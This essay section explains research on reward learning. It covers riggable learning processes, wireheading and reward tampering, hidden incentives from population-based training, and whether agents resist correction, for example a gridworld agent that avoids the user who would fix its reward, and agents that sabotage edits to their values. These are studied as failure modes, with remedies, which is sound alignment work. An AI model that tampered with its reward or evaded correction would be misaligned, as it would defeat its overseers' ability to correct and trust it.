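This kind of influence can still do harm. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as White or Black, depending on a coin flip, and earn a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

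They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of worlds, that gives the same average reward function after every history, so the same policies are best under both. For the child with independent parents, the uninfluenceable process assigns the reward 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to the world where both say "banker", and an even mix of R_B and R_D to worlds where they disagree. Once the mother has said "banker", these two kinds of world are equally likely, and their rewards average to exactly R_B. However, the reward for the world where both say "banker" penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent intended.

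### Losing under every candidate reward

A riggable learning process can make an agent choose an option that is worse under every reward function it might learn. In the earlier example, the child knows that the parents disagree. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| Choice | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Reward function learned | Score that counts |
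|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under either reward function, but the child asks the mother anyway because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that every outcome of some other policy would score higher, under every candidate reward, than any outcome of the chosen policy.

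They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. For any riggable process, the best policy does do this under some relabelling of the rewards. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It must also preserve weighted averages, so an even mix of two candidates becomes an even mix of their replacements. The example with the cost is a relabelling of the one without it that subtracts 1 from every candidate's score whenever the child asks the mother.

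The theorem does not imply that every agent with a riggable learning process gives up reward. If asking the mother carried no penalty, it would be no worse than asking the father under either reward function. But the learning process does not rule out a guaranteed loss, so whether the agent avoids one depends on the particular rewards.

### Asking needlessly, not asking, and asking the wrong parent

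Armstrong and colleagues tested the theory on a four-by-three grid. The father is one step west of the agent's starting square and the mother is two steps east. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. Taking the money earns 10 under R_B, taking the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and every step subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward is an even mix of R_B and R_D.

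The researchers trained two kinds of agent by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. The other agent uses the mother's answer even if it never asks her, and they treated that answer as the true reward.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Apparent value | True value | Agent that uses the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
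| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent's Q-values already reflect what the mother will say, but R_B takes effect only once the agent has visited her. The trip adds four steps and reduces reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, so making it sacrifices reward with certainty.

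In the second row, asking would replace the even mix with R_D, under which the agent can earn little. The agent takes the money instead and scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under the mix. The process is riggable even though the parents agree, because the agent can keep the mix by never asking.

In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is nearer, so no rigging is involved. When the parents agree, it averages 5.2 under the true reward. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45.

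The agent that uses the mother's answer could hardly have lost this comparison, because the researchers defined the true reward by the same rule that agent uses. The experiment is better evidence about the standard agent, since ordinary Q-learning produced all three failures even though the agent never reasoned about its own reward.

### Learning the reward that would have been

The second agent in the gridworld uses a general remedy. Developers choose a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. That reward depends only on the world and the default policy, so the agent's actual behaviour cannot change it. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk east to the mother.

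Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reward written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own reward. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximise the reward that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on.

The remedy is hard to apply because the agent has to predict what people would have said in circumstances that never occurred. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can learn to do so if people's feedback comes from stable causes that work the same way in real and imagined cases. They also warn that this may take a lot of computation. Designers also have to choose the default policy carefully, since a default of walking to the father would have made his answer the correct one.

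Everitt and colleagues point out a more basic problem, which is that the agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. Many useful corrections in refinement are of this kind. For example, people can object to endless volleys in Pong only after a trained agent plays them, and a cautious default policy might never have produced one.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a reward-learning process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. An unriggable process therefore requires developers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

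Another approach, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, treats the true reward as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. An agent that knows a source of feedback is unreliable then has no reason to manipulate that source, because doing so would not change the true reward. But designers must specify how feedback depends on the true reward, because the agent never observes the true reward and so cannot learn this relation from data. If they specify it wrongly, the agent could dismiss a valid correction. The agent may also seek information too aggressively, for instance by interrogating the user.

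### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the incentive by restricting the agent's actions. Wireheading means obtaining reward by interfering with the reward signal. Their agent holds two sets of beliefs. B predicts which state s an action a will lead to and which reward r the agent will then observe. C gives probabilities to different utility functions u, each of which says how good every state really is. The value of an action is

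V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s,r) u(s)

summed over states, rewards and utility functions. The agent treats the observed reward as evidence of how good the state is, so after observing r it keeps only the utility functions with u(s) = r. The average of u(s) is then r itself, and the formula reduces to expected reward. Without a further restriction, this agent is as prone to wireheading as an ordinary one.

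The restriction is that the agent may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r. In words, the reward it expects to observe must be as likely as its beliefs about utility say it should be. Suppose a chess program can earn −1, 0 or 1 and has no idea which positions are good, so that C gives each reward a probability of one third. If it could alter its sensor to always report 1, B would give that reward a probability near 1. The two disagree, so the restriction rules the action out.

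For the actions that remain, C can replace B in the formula. Averaging C(u | s,r) over the possible rewards then gives back C(u), and the value becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but no permitted action changes its expected conclusion about u. This is close to requiring that a process be unriggable.

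The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter also leave open how to specify C reliably. In principle, the check could also rule out winning over a judge, if C accurately reflects how often the resulting state deserves a high reward. An ordinary critic could not perform the check, because it stores expected returns rather than separate probabilities for rewards and utilities.

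### Does ordinary training create the incentive?

In the gridworld, the researchers built in a way for the agent to change its reward. The argument that the same problem threatens real training rests on three premises:

1. The agent's behaviour affects how developers refine the reward.
2. Training credits that behaviour for the resulting change in reward.
3. The agent can find behaviour that produces a favourable change.

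The agent's behaviour almost certainly affects how its reward model is refined. In the standard loop, people compare clips of the agent's behaviour, and in McKinney and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, narrower experience seemed to produce a different reward model. The effect would disappear if developers collected all the comparisons before training the agent. It would also fade if accurate judges saw behaviour so varied that r̂ converged to the same function whatever the agent did.

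The rewards used in the agent's targets determine whether training gives credit for a change in reward. In the gridworld, the agent's state includes the current reward function, so Q-learning treats a change of reward like any other transition. When the mother says "banker", the money is three steps away and the agent's position is worth 9.7. Bootstrapping carries this value back to earlier states, giving 9.6 one step earlier and 9.5 at the start.

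Suppose the reward stays frozen at the even mix for the whole episode. Going straight to the money is worth 4.9, while going to the mother first is worth 4.5, because her answer no longer affects any reward in the target. The agent has no reason to steer, but it also has no reason to ask when asking would help. If the parents always agree and either answer is equally likely, an agent that takes the money without asking averages 4.9 under the true reward, compared with 5.2 for one that asks.

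Ordinary preference learning is usually closer to the frozen version. Within a round, every reward in the critic's targets comes from the same r̂. Suppose some behaviour lowers the reward by 0.1 under this r̂ but would influence the judges so that the next round's r̂ gives higher rewards. The targets don't include this later gain, so training discourages the behaviour. Once the new r̂ is in use, training favours whatever it scores highly, which may not include the behaviour that led to the higher rewards. For a language model, the later gain can stay out of the targets even if developers update the reward model at every training step, because each response is a complete episode scored by a single version of r̂.

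Freezing the reward does not prevent every bad result that looks like steering. If judges favour flattery and the refitted r̂ then scores it highly, training will reinforce it. The policy would exploit this error in the current reward even if its behaviour had no effect on later refits.

The separation can also fail in a task that never ends, because the agent may keep earning rewards across several refits. If it can observe that a judge has become more lenient, its critic can learn that such states are valuable and credit the actions that led to them.

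Selection outside the learning algorithm can have a similar effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would pick it up with enough capacity and experience. They built two small tests in which a learner could do better by changing its own future data:

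- In a prediction task, the best honest prediction for two random targets was always 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable on the next step, and so easier to predict.
- In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent played each round against its own previous choice. Defecting paid more immediately, while cooperating helped its future self. The discount factor was 0, so the agent should have defected.

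Standard training methods passed these tests, but learners often failed when population-based training was added, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The copying step compares results after the learners' behaviour has changed their data, so it can favour learners that changed the data to their advantage. Q-learning sometimes failed even without such an outer loop, so setting γ to 0 does not guarantee that an agent ignores the future.

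In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the two small tests but not in the recommender. The experiments used artificial environments and did not refit a reward model. Still, a developer who takes several agents through every round of refinement and keeps the one with the highest final reward is running a crude outer loop similar to population-based training.

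The remaining premise is that the agent can find behaviour that steers refinement. In the gridworld, this behaviour takes one or two steps, which the agent can try in every episode. Trial and error would be much less effective in preference learning. If a refit uses 1,000 comparisons, a single response can change only one of them, and every later response benefits equally from any resulting change in the reward. The agent also has only a few dozen chances to observe the effect in a run with a few dozen refits.

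A system that understands how its developers train it does not need trial and error to discover that tampering with its reward would increase it. As Everitt and colleagues note, people can easily see this, so there is no reason in principle why a capable agent could not. It would then matter whether the agent is trying to increase its reward.

### What a TD-trained agent comes to value

In the formula for V(π), the agent chooses its policy to maximise the reward it will eventually have. Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, cites the paper by Armstrong and colleagues as an example of experts speaking loosely about this. Byrnes considers an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned value function. This agent cannot apply the reward function to imagined situations, so it compares plans using the value function's estimates. The reward changes those estimates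 only after the agent has acted.

On this view, the agent can correctly predict that a plan would bring a high reward and still reject it, because the critic gives the plan a low value. Byrnes compares this to people who know that cocaine produces intense pleasure but feel no desire for it because they have never tried it. Reading about the drug does not change their motivation as taking it would.

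An agent trained with TD learning might never come to value the reward signal itself, in part because the critic changes only when there is a TD error. Suppose the critic already predicts reward accurately from signs that the task is going well. If the agent then discovers that a particular signal in a computer delivers the reward, this signal predicts nothing new, so there is no TD error and the signal gains no value. Byrnes adds that signals slightly before an unexpected reward tend to get the credit, which also makes the agent less likely to value the reward signal itself. Byrnes expects a weak desire for reward that competes with other desires, although even this is not certain.

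This objection applies to plans that the agent has never tried, where the critic must generalise from other experience. It does not undermine the gridworld results, because those agents had visited the parents many times and their Q-values already reflected the consequences.

*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of a series of essays on alignment, gives a less reassuring account of how the critic will generalise. It describes a hypothetical chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings and can read the internal states of the model that predicts how users will reply. The critic might learn to value honesty, since people give low ratings to statements they recognise as false. But telling users what they already believe predicts ratings better than honesty does, and is about as simple to represent. Each time a false answer goes unnoticed and gets a high rating,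 the TD error weakens the critic's preference for honesty. With more training, the critic may come to value the reward itself or something closely tied to it.

The two accounts disagree mainly about which pattern the critic settles on. If judges never made mistakes in training, being right and pleasing the judge would predict the same rewards, and TD errors could not distinguish between them. Each mistake by a judge gives the critic evidence that pleasing the judge predicts reward better than being right does. Refinement with more accurate labels would remove some of this evidence, whereas refinement that repeats the judges' mistakes would strengthen it. Both accounts are arguments about a hypothetical design, without experiments. According to the essay, current language models do not have separate parts for planning and evaluation, and much of their behaviour comes from imitating human text.

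Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, raised a different objection in a discussion with Byrnes, arguing that an agent should be able to apply its reward function directly to the outcomes it imagines instead of learning to predict what reward it will receive. An agent that predicts its reward can expect a high reward from a plan to tamper with the reward's source. If it evaluates the plan with its present reward function, tampering gains it nothing unless that function already assigns the outcome a high reward. Demski conceded that writing the reward function by hand is also dangerous.

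Byrnes replied that the agent is already close to what Demski wants, because it judges plans by its current value function, and the reward is more like an outside influence that occasionally changes that function. Demski found this reasonable but doubted that any set of rewards could rule out a critic that values the wrong thing, and he did not want rewards to be the only kind of feedback.

Part of the disagreement disappears when the reward is r̂. A planner can apply r̂ to any state it can represent, so an agent can learn r̂ from people and also use it to evaluate outcomes directly. The danger Demski describes arises when the agent instead predicts the reward that a later version of r̂ will assign. Evaluating outcomes with the current r̂ removes that reason to tamper, but it doesn't correct any errors in r̂.

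### Would the agent resist a correction?

Using the present reward to judge the future can create a new problem, because an agent that foresees that a correction will change its later behaviour may evaluate the correction as a loss.

In A-B-C, suppose again that r̂ gives 0.2 for staying in B. Under r̂, staying forever has a value of 2 and moving on has a value of 0.9. If the agent predicts that a correction is about to make it move on, it expects to lose 1.1 in return, as measured by its current r̂. It would prevent the correction if doing so lowered that return by less than 1.1, even though its reward for staying is wrong.

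Everitt and colleagues show the possibilities in a gridworld containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function pays for rocks. Passing a square with the user on it corrects the error, and other squares let the agent change the reward function itself. They work out the best behaviour for three kinds of agent:

| What the agent maximises | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
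| Whatever reward it will receive | Changes the reward function to pay for both, then collects both |
| Its present reward, allowing for how a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its present reward, as if it would keep pursuing that reward | Does not avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The last agent's calculations leave out how a correction would change its future choices, so it does not resist correction. The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the function scores states of the world, not later versions of itself.

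The form of the TD target can determine whether an agent takes outside intervention into account. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied cases in which a supervisor or a fault replaces the action the agent chose. The maximum in the Q-learning target ignores what the agent will actually do next, and Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning's solution is therefore the best policy for a world without interventions. Sarsa, a related method, uses the Q-value of the next action:

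r + γQ̂(s′,a′)

Sarsa also ignores interventions if a′ is the action the agent's own policy would choose. If a′ is instead the action actually taken, Sarsa learns the interventions' effect and may avoid states where they happen. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, can go further and favour policies that avoid triggering an intervention.

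Suppose an agent in A-B-C has learned a value of 2 for staying in B, but a supervisor now always makes it move on. A has a second exit worth 1.5. Q-learning still values going to B at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent goes there and the supervisor intervenes. Sarsa with the actual next action values going to B at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent takes the exit. Ignoring the supervisor makes the Q-learner easier to control, but it gets a true reward of 0.81 instead of 1.5 because its estimate assumes it can stay in B. For the same reason, as Langlois and Everitt note, such an agent will not learn to avoid damage to itself.

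These results concern changed actions, but Everitt and colleagues suggest that they carry over to changed rewards, so that Q-learning may naturally ignore a future correction of its reward while some versions of Sarsa may not. Even an agent that accepts a correction would keep acting on its old values until its critic learned new ones from the corrected reward.

An agent that plans with its critic may behave differently from the method that trained the critic. Byrnes expects such an agent, by default, to try to sabotage the process that edits its values, because new values would make it less likely to achieve its current goals. The rock collector avoids the user for the same reason. Byrnes thinks the agent could instead come to value the editing process itself, but suspects that developers would need tools for reading the agent's internal concepts to make this happen reliably.

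Everitt and colleagues propose combining two of the designs above. The agent would learn its reward by a process it cannot influence, and would ignore the possibility of people later changing that process. If the learning went wrong, developers could switch off the learning process and set the reward themselves, and the agent would have no incentive to stop them. It would also have no incentive to protect its reward from accidental changes.
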